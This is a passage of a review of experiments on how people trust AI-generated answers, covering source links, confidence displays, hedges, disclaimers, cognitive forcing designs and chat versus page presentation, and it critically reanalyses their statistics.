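Agreement among the answers was a poor guide on one question, a logic puzzle that asks who has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest child in her family and has a brother, while Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has brothers. The correct answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers opened by naming Keira. The two that named Clarissa still gave a careful reader a reason to work through the puzzle. Participants in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues had no such warning when two assessments from the same model agreed.

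### The same text with and without an AI label

When people compare Google with ChatGPT, they see different texts, so their trust may depend on the wording as well as on knowing that an AI wrote it. Li and Aral kept the wording the same. In spring 2024 they showed the answers Google's AI had given to nine queries to 4,927 people, a sample that matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Five of the queries were policy questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime. The others concerned inflation, jobs that AI might replace, vaccines and climate change.

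Li and Aral randomly assigned participants to six groups of about 800. One group saw the plain text and learned that an AI had written it. A second saw the same text in the box that Google uses for extracts from web pages, and learned that no AI had written it. The other four groups each saw the AI version with one addition: links to sources, coloured highlighting for certain and uncertain statements, the percentage of users who had found the information helpful, or an explanation of how AI search works.

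Participants rated how accurate, believable, complete, trustworthy and unbiased each answer was, from 1 to 7. Li and Aral call the average of these ratings "trust", but it measures credibility. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend. The table shows how much each group's average differed from that of the group with the plain AI answer.

| What the group saw | Credibility | Willingness to share |
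|---|---|---|
| Text presented as ordinary search | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Links to sources | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Helpfulness percentage | +0.02 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Explanation of AI search | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less than ordinary search, but this result failed one of their own checks. When they reassigned participants to groups at random 500 times, chance alone produced a difference in credibility as large as the AI label's measured effect 27% of the time. Their first calculation probably overstated the certainty of the result because it treated all 44,343 ratings as independent, although each person had given nine of them.

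The label's effect on sharing did pass, at 2.4%. People may be more wary of sharing AI text than of believing it, perhaps because a friend might think less of them. But the layout changed along with the label, so the box that Google uses for extracts could also explain the difference. Both groups read a single merged text, so the experiment didn't test whether people trust a merged answer more or less than a list of links.

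The average was small, but the differences between groups were larger. People with a college degree, people who had worked in technology, frequent users of AI and Republicans all rated AI answers higher than others did. Sundar's account of interface cues would predict this, since the same label can bring different beliefs to mind.

### Links, highlighting and helpfulness scores

Links had a small but more reliable effect. They raised the average rating by 0.09 points, equivalent to one person in eleven rating the answer a full point higher, with no change in anyone else's rating. In the reshuffling check, chance produced a difference this large only 3% of the time. Links raised credibility more among people without a degree, people outside the technology industry and Democrats. Those groups had also rated AI answers lower, so links may raise credibility most among people who start out doubtful.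 However, the effect of links didn't vary significantly with how often people used AI, which doesn't fit this explanation.

Links significantly raised credibility for three of the nine queries. One of these was about government policies to fight inflation. Google's answer wrongly included measures that governments use against falling prices, such as higher public spending and tax cuts, and one of its links led to an article about fighting deflation. The links therefore made a mistaken answer more credible to people, even though one link could have alerted them to the mistake.

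Highlighting lowered credibility on average. Green marked statements for which Google had likely found similar content, and orange marked those for which it had found different content or none. Li and Aral write that highlighting lowers trust whether it signals high or low confidence, but their figures suggest that orange caused nearly all of the drop. Answers with orange alone scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, answers with both colours were about as credible as plain ones, while answers with orange alone scored about 0.33 points lower than plain ones. People seem to have responded to what the colours meant rather than to highlighting itself.

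Helpfulness percentages appear to have no effect in the table because the high and low ones cancelled out. Answers with a low percentage (5% to 35%) scored 0.21 points below answers with a high one (65% to 95%). Again assuming equal numbers, a high percentage added about 0.12 points, more than links did, and a low one took away about 0.09. Li and Aral had drawn the percentages at random, so the percentages carried no information about the answers. A company could easily inflate such a number.

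The explanation of AI search, based on Google's description of its strengths and limits, had no effect on average, but it made people without a degree and people who had never used generative AI more willing to share the answers. Like any fixed notice, it could not help them tell which answers were right.

### Links that lead nowhere

Li and Aral also tested whether it matters if the links work. For seven of the nine answers, they prepared a second version with one bad link, which was broken in five answers and led to an irrelevant page in two. Each participant in the group with links saw a bad link in three answers, chosen at random. A bad link lowered credibility by 0.02 points, which was not significant. The data are consistent with a drop of up to about 0.05, still smaller than the gain from having links.

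This evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, links raise trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated". Each answer had only one bad link among working ones, and participants had to open that link to notice the problem. Few can have done so, since people with links made about one extra click for every three answers and spent six seconds longer on each page. The experiment shows that people overlook a bad link among good ones, but not that an answer with only bad links would gain as much trust.

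In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how links affect trust in ChatGPT's answers. Their 303 participants each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw answers with no links, one link or five. The links came either from a web search for the answer's text or from another participant's question. Average trust was 7.73 without links, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one link and five was not significant.

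Relevant links raised trust by 0.39 points and random, irrelevant ones by only about 0.13, after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random links increase trust, but they did not test the 0.13 increase directly. They also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, the same simplification that made Li and Aral's label effect look more certain than it was. The two experiments' results are consistent if people notice irrelevant links when all of them are irrelevant but miss a single bad one.

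Participants in this experiment could check a link by hovering over it to see its address, and they did so for 9.8% of the answers that had links. They trusted an answer less when they had checked its links, but this doesn't show that checking lowers trust, because people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it. Extra links encouraged checking, with 58% of people who had five links checking at least once, compared with 25% of those who had one. Designers who want readers to check sources might therefore have a reason to show several links, even though the extra links don't increase trust.

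### Where the citations appear

Readers are more likely to look at sources they can see. Jiangen He and Jiqun Liu tested this in two experiments with different participants and rules. In both, people questioned an AI about a policy and wrote a short essay. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) compared four layouts with a version that showed no sources, using 394 participants. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) compared the same four layouts without the control, using 372 participants, and required everyone to cite at least four sources.

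The table gives averages per person from the second experiment. A source card contained a page's title, its website and a short extract.

| Layout | Times the pointer rested on a source card | Times a person opened a source |
|---|---|---|
| List behind a button | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Card that pops up over the citation | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| Cards below each answer | 26.0 | 2.2 |
| Cards in a sidebar, level with the text they support | 33.1 | 2.6 |

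Visible cards drew far more attention, but people opened the most sources when they had to click to see them, perhaps because someone who has already clicked once is ready to read. They opened the fewest with pop-up cards, possibly because the extract on the card seemed to be enough. People opened few sources with any of the designs, even though each person saw about 26 citations and had to use some of them in an essay. Someone with an everyday question would probably open fewer.

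He and Liu found that the layout had little effect on trust. In their second experiment, it had no significant effect on trust, confidence or how transparent the system seemed. In the first, no layout differed significantly in credibility from the version without sources, although credibility ratings for the sidebar rose with the number of citations. These results seem to conflict with the finding that links raise trust, but each group had only about 80 people, too few to detect an effect as small as the one Li and Aral found.

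The evidence that a sidebar persuades people is weak. He and Liu report that the sidebar made people agree more with claims about the topic, which would be worrying if it did so regardless of the evidence. Their statistical model puts the odds of a larger rise in agreement at 6.6 times the odds without sources, but this estimate is for a conversation with no citations, in which the sidebar would have been empty. With 26 citations, the estimate falls to about 1.4 times. The drop per citation was not significant, so neither number is precise.

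The second experiment suggested that the sidebar might help people's reasoning. In essays graded by an AI, people with the sidebar combined sources less well than people with the list behind a button when there were few citations. The sidebar group did better as citations increased, and matched the other group at about 22. A sidebar may help people keep track of many sources but distract them when there are few. However, the number of citations depended on what people asked and how long they kept asking, so some of the improvement may be due to more diligent participants.

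### When a link is evidence

The presence of a link may not help readers judge whether an answer is right, because some AI systems attach links to most of their answers. Aral and colleagues found links on 92% of Google's AI answers to queries unrelated to Covid, and on 50% of its answers to queries about Covid. If right and wrong answers are equally likely to have links, the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, so a link shouldn't change a reader's confidence in the answer.

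The content of the linked page is separate evidence. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and adds links to 92% of both its right and wrong answers. Suppose also that the linked page supports the answer 90% of the time when the answer is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong.

| What the reader finds out | Frequency with right answers | Frequency with wrong answers | Ratio | Chance that the answer is right |
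|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer has a link | 92% | 92% | 1 | 80% |
| The linked page supports it | 90% | 30% | 3 | 92% |
| The linked page doesn't support it | 10% | 70% | 1/7 | 36% |

Readers learn nothing from merely seeing a link, but they may learn a good deal by opening it, especially if the page fails to support the answer. Figures comparing how often citations support right and wrong claims are hard to find. Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of medical answers in which roughly 30% of a leading system's claims lacked support from the sources it cited. Some of those claims may have been true, because a model can state a fact correctly and cite the wrong page, so the figure isn't an error rate. To make the comparison, researchers would have to record support separately for right and wrong claims.

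Checking an answer by opening its links also has limits. The source may be wrong and support a wrong answer. And if an AI draws on three pages that agree and leaves out two that don't, every link will support the answer, but the reader won't learn of the dispute, which an ordinary list of search results might have revealed.

A system can also check whether its answer is supported and tell readers what it finds. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed crowd workers pairs of answers to the same question. One answer drew on relevant documents, while the other drew on less relevant ones or only on the model's memory. Workers said which answer they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with one of three kinds of explanation. The explanations listed the supporting passages, linked each statement to its source, or described what an answer had left out. If an answer came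 from memory, workers were told that it had no traceable origin.

Workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and 165 of 300 with them. The first figure does not mean they did worse than guessing, because they could also say that they trusted both answers equally. Linking each statement to its source changed workers' minds in favour of the better answer most often (27 in 100 comparisons), followed by listing the passages (23) and pointing out omissions (19).

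The explanations worked under favourable conditions. Łajewska and Balog made sure that every one was truthful, so a notice about missing sources appeared only with the weaker answer. A commercial system would sometimes attach such a notice to a good answer or leave it off a bad one. Even so, workers did not prefer the better answer in 45% of comparisons with explanations. Some chose the weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Their comments also suggest that sources mattered mainly for factual questions. For matters of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best, several saw no need for sources. The study was small, with only 21 participants, six of whom supplied 180 of the 300 judgements.

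## Do confidence displays, warnings and checking aids help people trust selectively?

These tools can help people reject an AI's wrong answers, but the gains are usually modest, and people often reject more of its right answers too. Confidence displays show how sure the system is of each answer, using a percentage, coloured text or a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Warnings remind users that the system can make mistakes, usually in the same words every time. Checking aids make an answer easier to verify or make users think before they accept it.

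### Confidence has to track accuracy

A confidence display helps people trust selectively only if high-confidence answers are right more often than low-confidence ones. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that nine in ten of the answers it marks "90%" are right.

| Model | Right among the 80 marked "90%" | Right among the 20 marked "40%" |
|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 72 (90%) | 8 (40%) |
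| Badly calibrated | 64 (80%) | 16 (80%) |

A user with time to check 20 answers would choose the ones marked "40%". She would find 12 of the 20 errors with the well-calibrated model but only four with the other, the same number she could expect from checking 20 answers at random.

Good calibration isn't enough to help people trust selectively. A model that marked every answer "80%" and got 80% of them right would be perfectly calibrated, but its labels would be no more useful than a fixed notice. An overconfident model that showed "99%" for answers with a 90% chance of being right, and "70%" for those with a 40% chance, could still help a user spot the riskier answers.

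*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reported that language models systematically failed to convey their uncertainty. Models have changed a great deal since then, so developers need to test the calibration of the model they use.

What the display measures also matters. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) highlighted the words that GPT-4o had given a low probability while writing. A word can have a low probability because the fact is doubtful, but also because there were several good ways to phrase the sentence.

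Users may misread even an accurate confidence percentage. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people who use AI. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

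### Answers that begin "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested expressions of uncertainty on 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source. Most also saw answers from an AI that got four of the eight right. In two groups, half of the AI's answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but it seems like").

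| Hedges | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| First person | 90.2% | 52.2% | 38.0 points |
| Impersonal | 88.7% | 59.9% | 28.8 points |

The researchers had placed the hedges at random on right and wrong answers, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were right. They may have helped by prompting people to look for evidence. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet themselves for about 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

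Overall accuracy was significantly higher with first-person hedges (72.8%) than without hedges (63.9%), but people who had no AI did about as well (74.2%). The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, so the results probably exaggerate how much people gain from doubting an AI. First-person hedges, but not impersonal ones, also made people less willing to use the system, lowering that rating from 3.25 to 2.91 on a 5-point scale.

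A much larger experiment found smaller effects. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one answer, either right or wrong, about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, again unrelated to whether the answer was right. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62.

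The confidence display therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and its effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. If the two effects add up, a display that was always correct would widen the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers from about 0.15 points to 0.3, which is still small on a 5-point scale. Some participants saw "85%" or "30%" instead of words. Taken literally, these figures mean that an answer is probably right or probably wrong, but they did not change ratings significantly more than the words did.

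Warren and colleagues then revealed whether the answer was right. On average, trust rose by 0.45 points after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. They conclude that confident errors are especially damaging and that cautious displays may be preferable. But trust may have fallen further after confident errors partly because it started higher, and a display that understates confidence would lead people to check correct answers. Participants also made no decisions, and the questions were not their own, so people with a personal stake might pay more attention to the display.

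### A warning on every answer

A disclaimer that never changes might still make people more careful with every answer. Bo and colleagues tested this with 400 people, who answered law-school admission questions and estimated the number of objects in photographs. Participants answered first on their own, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which was good about half the time. One group saw a disclaimer after every piece of advice that began "Remember to verify this information". A second group saw improbable words highlighted, and a third saw the AI's reasoning without its final answer.

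The table covers the law-school questions, and only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| Design | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Withholding the answer and highlighting both made people follow bad advice less often, but people also seemed to follow good advice less often. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of good to bad advice followed, and it did not do so in the estimation task. This is weak evidence for disclaimers, because the result was only just significant (p = 0.04) in an experiment that tested three designs on two tasks. Final accuracy did not differ significantly on either task.

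Participants also saw the disclaimer only four times. Bo and colleagues note that people learn to ignore warnings that keep appearing without cause, so the effect may fade in a product used every day. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that disclaimers were ineffective even among 52 mostly young, highly educated and technically literate people. The researchers relied on ratings and did not measure whether participants read the disclaimer, so it is unclear whether they ignored it or read it and it didn't affect their ratings.

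### Making people think first

Some designs discourage people from quickly accepting an AI's suggestion by making them wait for it or commit to an answer before seeing it. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several of them on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. The AI was right 75% of the time.

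When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation straight away chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who used the forcing designs. They chose the correct ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% with forcing. People without any AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing undid only part of the harm.

Overall accuracy was 56% without forcing and 57% with it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Forcing raised accuracy by much more when the AI was wrong, but there were far fewer of those questions.

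The forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that making people answer first works better than the other designs. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first, and those who saw only the advice still switched to bad advice 56% of the time. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatry. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

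Asking people questions about the AI's work has not been clearly better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group clicked "Proceed" before giving a final assessment. The others first had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, consider what would happen if the plan's most important step failed or changed, or do both.

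None of these exercises significantly improved accuracy or reduced overreliance compared with clicking "Proceed". People who identified assumptions did significantly better than those who considered a failed step, perhaps because looking for an assumption is closer to looking for a mistake. Everyone had to write feedback on the AI's work and could earn a bonus for doing it well, so even the "Proceed" group was more alert than ordinary users would be. This may have left little room for the exercises to help.

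### Linking claims to evidence

Interfaces can also make AI answers easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. *PaperTrail* aims to make checking easier for researchers who ask an AI about scientific papers. It splits the papers and the AI's answers into separate claims and matches them, so users can see which claims in an answer lack support and which claims from the papers are missing.

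Twenty-six researchers at NASA edited two AI-written drafts, one comparing four papers on Mars exploration and the other defending one of those papers. They used PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary interface, which linked sentences to passages in the papers, for the other. Each draft was about 300 words long, and the instructions suggested spending 20 minutes on it.

Average trust in the AI was 4.22 out of 7 with the ordinary interface and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a significant difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Reliance, measured by how little people changed the draft (1 means no changes), was 0.73 with the ordinary interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, which was not a significant difference. Participants were about equally confident in their edited texts with both interfaces, but rated PaperTrail as less usable (4.48, against 5.05).

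The researchers suggest three reasons why people trusted the AI less but did not edit more. Learning an unfamiliar interface may have taken time and attention away from editing. Participants may have distrusted the AI but trusted PaperTrail to alert them to its errors, and so left the unflagged parts of the draft alone. Or PaperTrail may have reassured some people, who then edited less, and alarmed others, who edited more, so that the two effects cancelled out.

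They also discuss obstacles that would affect any such tool. People tend to rely on quick, intuitive judgement even when they know they should be careful, and they seldom find out whether their edits made a text more accurate. More than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time, which the system's slow responses made worse. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

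With the ordinary interface, people who trusted the AI more tended to edit less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail, trust and editing were almost unrelated (0.06). Either misplaced faith in PaperTrail or a mixture of opposite reactions could produce this pattern, and the study can't show which explanation is right.

The measure of reliance is also crude. Someone who deleted the one false claim in a draft would have used PaperTrail well but would score almost the same as someone who changed nothing. The researchers did not assess the quality of the edited texts, and with 26 people they could easily have missed a modest change in editing. They also excluded 12 others who finished the study, some of whom rushed through without using the features. Ordinary users might therefore gain even less from the tool.

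### Questioning AI in real conversations

Participants in experiments know they are being studied, so records of ordinary use are a helpful comparison. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of AI answers and user replies from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to contribute. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to something that could be checked. Users questioned the answer in 28.7% of those replies, by asking for its basis or disputing it.

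Users questioned hedged answers only slightly more often than other answers. The ratio of users who asked for evidence to users who simply carried on was 10% higher after a hedged answer, and the equivalent ratio for disputing the answer was 4% higher. Both ratios were nearly a quarter higher when the AI suggested checking. The hedges and suggestions may not have caused these differences, because an AI may hedge or recommend checking on questions where users would have been doubtful anyway.

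Many users had little to check. About 32% of the answers seemed to appeal to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. False matches in the automated search inflated the first figure, and the saved records may have lost some sources. Even after a correction for false matches, appeals to authority were about 16 times as common as web addresses.

Users questioned the AI much more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned the AI at least 71% of the time. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%), perhaps because users can see a mistake immediately when a command fails.

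Biswas and Lin could not see whether people searched elsewhere, so their figures may understate how often people check. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they verified answers some of the time. They most often looked for more information online and seldom asked the AI how confident it was. Neither source shows whether the answers people doubted were correct or wrong.

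*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) is more relevant because its researchers planted false information in the AI's answers. Among the 77 participants, those who relied less on the false information tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently after verifying the AI's response. Those who relied on it more kept going back to the AI's text. A checking aid that only makes the AI's text easier to consult might therefore reinforce that habit.

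### What the extra caution costs

Some of these designs slow users down and annoy them. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, withholding the answer nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice in the estimation task, and highlighting also increased it. The disclaimer added hardly any time. All three made the advice seem less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate. Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated the forcing designs as more complex, and that people who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its design by satisfaction ratings could easily remove the features that help people catch errors.

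Whether hedging improves decisions depends on how many of the hedged answers are wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, an impersonal hedge lowered acceptance of right answers from 94.8% to 83.1% and raised rejection of wrong ones from 32.8% to 48.0%. People therefore made about 12 fewer correct decisions for every 100 right answers that were hedged, and about 15 more for every 100 wrong ones. At those rates, hedging improves decisions overall only if at least 43% of the hedged answers are wrong. For first-person hedges, the threshold is about 31%.

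Suppose each of the two models from the start of this section put an impersonal hedge on the 20 answers it marked "40%". Users would gain about one correct decision overall with the well-calibrated model, which got 12 of those answers wrong, and lose about one with the badly calibrated model, which got only four wrong. The thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions. They also treat every mistake as equally serious. Accepting a wrong drug dose is usually much worse than doubting a correct one and looking it up, so a medical chatbot could reasonably hedge more often than one that suggests recipes.

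## Is the same information believed more in a conversation than on a page?

People seem to find false information more believable in a conversation than on a page, and so become worse at telling it apart from accurate information. The evidence is stronger for spoken answers than for typed ones, and most of it comes from people who watched or read someone else's conversation. When people use a chatbot themselves, they often find it quick and useful, but it isn't clear that they trust it more than a dashboard of charts.

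### What a conversation adds

A chatbot presents the same words differently from a page. Its answer follows a question, so it looks like one person's reply to another. The text usually appears a little at a time, as if someone were typing it. The person who asked may also feel that the answer is meant for her rather than for a general audience, as a page is.

These features could lead people to assume that a chatbot is honest. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate, which includes trying to tell the truth. If people apply social rules to computers, they may expect the same of a chatbot. Truth-default theory, from communication research, holds that people assume messages are honest unless something makes them suspicious. This assumption works well enough between people, who mostly tell the truth, but a language model can state a falsehood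 without the hesitation that might give a person away.

### The same answers as a page, a chat and a voice

Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in two experiments with 1,222 people in the UK, reported in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. In the first, 556 people received answers to six general-knowledge questions, such as how many people died when the Titanic sank. One group read the answers on what looked like Wikipedia pages. Another watched screen recordings of ChatGPT typing them out, and a third watched videos of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, reading them aloud. All three groups received the same text.

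Half of the answers were accurate, and the others each contained two to four errors. Some were factual errors, and others were contradictions that a reader could notice without knowing the subject. For example, one answer correctly advised making loud noises when you meet a wolf, but said this would keep the wolf from noticing you. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was.

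The second experiment had 666 participants and used four of the six questions. Half the participants saw or heard versions without brand names. The table shows how discernment differed between the formats.

| Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and page | Lower with voice (p < 0.001) | Lower with voice (p = 0.008) |
| Voice and typed chat | Lower with voice (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.665) |
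| Typed chat and page | No significant difference (p = 0.212) | Lower with typed chat (p = 0.029) |

Voice did worse than the page in both experiments, while typed chat did significantly worse only in the second. Anderl and colleagues had predicted the chat result after exploring data from the first experiment, so it wasn't a chance discovery among many comparisons. They had also dropped a question about the number of bones in the body, for which the chat and voice groups had rated the wrong answer slightly higher than the right one. Dropping it should have made a chat effect harder to find. But a single result at p = 0.029 is modest evidence, and another experiment could easily miss the effect.

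The effects were also fairly small. The interaction between format and accuracy, which measures how much discernment depended on format, accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings in the first experiment and 2% in the second, after setting aside other effects. Accuracy itself accounted for 22% and 6%. People could still tell accurate answers from partly wrong ones to some extent, but less well in a conversation.

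Brand names made no detectable difference. A generic encyclopedia, chatbot and voice assistant produced the same pattern of results as Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Alexa.

Participants rated online encyclopedias as more trustworthy overall than chatbots or voice assistants, but they rated particular answers as more credible when a chatbot or voice assistant gave them. Someone who says she doesn't trust chatbots may therefore still believe what one tells her about appendicitis.

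### Does social presence explain it?

On scales from 1 to 7, participants also rated social presence (the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being) and how easy the information was to understand.

| Average rating | Page | Typed chat | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social presence, first experiment | 2.49 | 3.72 | 3.41 |
| Social presence, second experiment | 2.56 | 3.53 | 3.26 |
| Ease of understanding, first experiment | 5.97 | 5.95 | 5.61 |
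| Ease of understanding, second experiment | 5.90 | 5.77 | 5.45 |

People felt more social presence in both kinds of conversation than on the page, and those who felt more of it gave higher credibility ratings. This fits the idea that people show a machine the same good faith they would show a person. However, the difference in credibility between pages and conversations hardly shrank when Anderl and colleagues accounted for social presence, ease of understanding and enjoyment together. They suggest that these influences partly cancelled each other out, since voice was harder to follow and people enjoyed it less.

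The analysis can't show that social presence caused the higher ratings, because the researchers didn't vary it separately. They were also trying to explain average credibility, not how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. If social presence raised belief in every answer by the same amount, people would be no worse at telling them apart. Social presence would make people worse at this only if it led them to check less or raised their belief more in wrong answers than in right ones, and these experiments tested neither.

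Processing fluency doesn't explain the results for voice well, because people found voice harder to understand than the page but more credible. A likelier reason is that listeners usually hear each sentence only once, while readers can go back and compare sentences that contradict each other. If so, a voice assistant that also displayed its answer on a screen might help people notice contradictions.

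Participants in these experiments watched conversations without choosing or asking the questions, and each conversation had only one question and one answer. Anderl and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger in real use, partly because social presence may grow as people become familiar with a chatbot. But it could also be weaker, because people who need the answer have more reason to check it and can ask about anything that looks odd. The typed chat differed from the page in both its layout and the gradual appearance of its text, so the experiments can't show which difference mattered.

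### Health claims in an article, a chat and a forum

A later experiment used still images, so nobody saw text appear gradually. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 people in Poland four health claims as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a forum post. Two claims were true according to a fact-checking service: that soaking the feet in warm water can help with a fever, and that vitamin C supplements don't prevent infections. One false claim promoted drinking one's own urine as a treatment, and the other said that 80% of patients with high blood pressure don't need drugs. Participants rated each claim's credibility from 1 to 5.

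| Format | True claims | False claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.5 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.4 |

Format made no significant difference to the scores of true claims, but false claims scored 0.38 points higher (a little under half a standard deviation) in the ChatGPT conversation than in the article, and higher still in the forum. The gap between true and false claims was therefore about half as large with ChatGPT as with the article.

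The forum result suggests that the effect doesn't depend on AI, because the forum posts appeared to come from people. It also shows that a chat format can affect belief even when the text appears all at once. Experience with chatbots didn't appear to protect participants, since frequent users rated the ChatGPT texts about the same as those who seldom used chatbots (a correlation of 0.01).

Features other than conversation could also explain the result. The poster's username in the forum hinted at medical expertise, which could explain much of the forum's effect. The article had a photograph and sharing buttons, which may have made people more wary of its false claims. The experiment had no plain-text version for comparison, so it is impossible to tell whether the conversations made people less wary or the article made them more so. It also used only two false claims, and most participants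 were young women, many of them students.

These results may help explain why format made no substantial difference to credibility in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*. Anderl and colleagues suggest that the chat in that experiment didn't feel enough like a conversation. Or format may matter mainly when information is false, in which case an experiment without planted errors could easily find no effect.

### When the speaker refuses to say

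Conversation can also make people more suspicious. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater, 2024) examined how people react when someone openly withholds a fact. In the first experiment, 1,811 people imagined choosing a restaurant in Los Angeles. Some saw a page from the review site Yelp, some heard a recorded phone call to the restaurant, and some did both.

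When the restaurant's hygiene grade was missing, people who heard the call were much less willing to eat there than those who saw the Yelp page. They were also more likely to remember that the grade was missing. They were even less willing to eat there if the employee paused before saying "I'm not prepared to share that information". People who had both the call and the Yelp page reacted less strongly than those who had only the call.

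The wording could explain part of this difference, since an outright refusal sounds worse than a dash on a web page. The two later experiments made a closer comparison. In one, with 905 people, Google's voice assistant said the owner had decided not to report the grade, while the Yelp page said "Not Reported by Owner". People were less willing to eat at the restaurant after hearing the assistant or reading its chat than after seeing the page, and hearing it had the larger effect.

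The last experiment had 801 participants and used the same sentence in both formats, saying that a dog walker "has not enabled the customer references feature on his account". People who heard the assistant say this were less likely to hire him than people who read it in a screenshot. Since the wording was the same, something else must explain the difference, possibly that one group heard the sentence while the other read it.

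Grice's account of conversation can explain both the trust and the suspicion. Listeners judge what a speaker says against what a cooperative speaker could have said instead. In an example from Gurney and colleagues, a restaurant says "no rats were seen in the kitchen on three days last week", and listeners infer that someone saw rats on the other days. People who expect a speaker to be helpful will usually believe a plain statement but wonder about a refusal.

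This suspicion depends on people knowing that something is missing. If a chatbot gives one of two disputed drug doses without mentioning the other, the user sees no refusal to react to. If it says it found conflicting doses, or can't answer part of the question, she may notice and remember this better than she would on a page. However, Gurney and colleagues collected their data in 2017 and 2019, and participants made only imaginary choices. People who have since become used to chatbots declining requests may see a refusal as routine.

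### Chatbots and dashboards

People who use a chatbot themselves can ask follow-up questions, which might help them find mistakes. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, four groups could explore the same kinds of explanation through different interfaces. One group used a dashboard with a tab for each kind. Two used simple chatbots with buttons and fixed replies, and one of these chatbots steered people towards the factors they had said mattered to them. The fourth group typed questions to a chatbot based on GPT-4.

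| Interface | Switched when wrong and the AI was right | Held firm when right and the AI was wrong | Average time in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 35% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Button chatbot | 60% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Button chatbot with steering | 52% | 26% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 48% | 11% | 62 minutes |

He and colleagues write in their summary that the conversational interface led to higher trust than the dashboard, but none of their trust scales showed a significant difference. The button chatbots and the dashboard also had similar effects on reliance. Putting the explanations into a dialogue therefore seems to have made little difference by itself.

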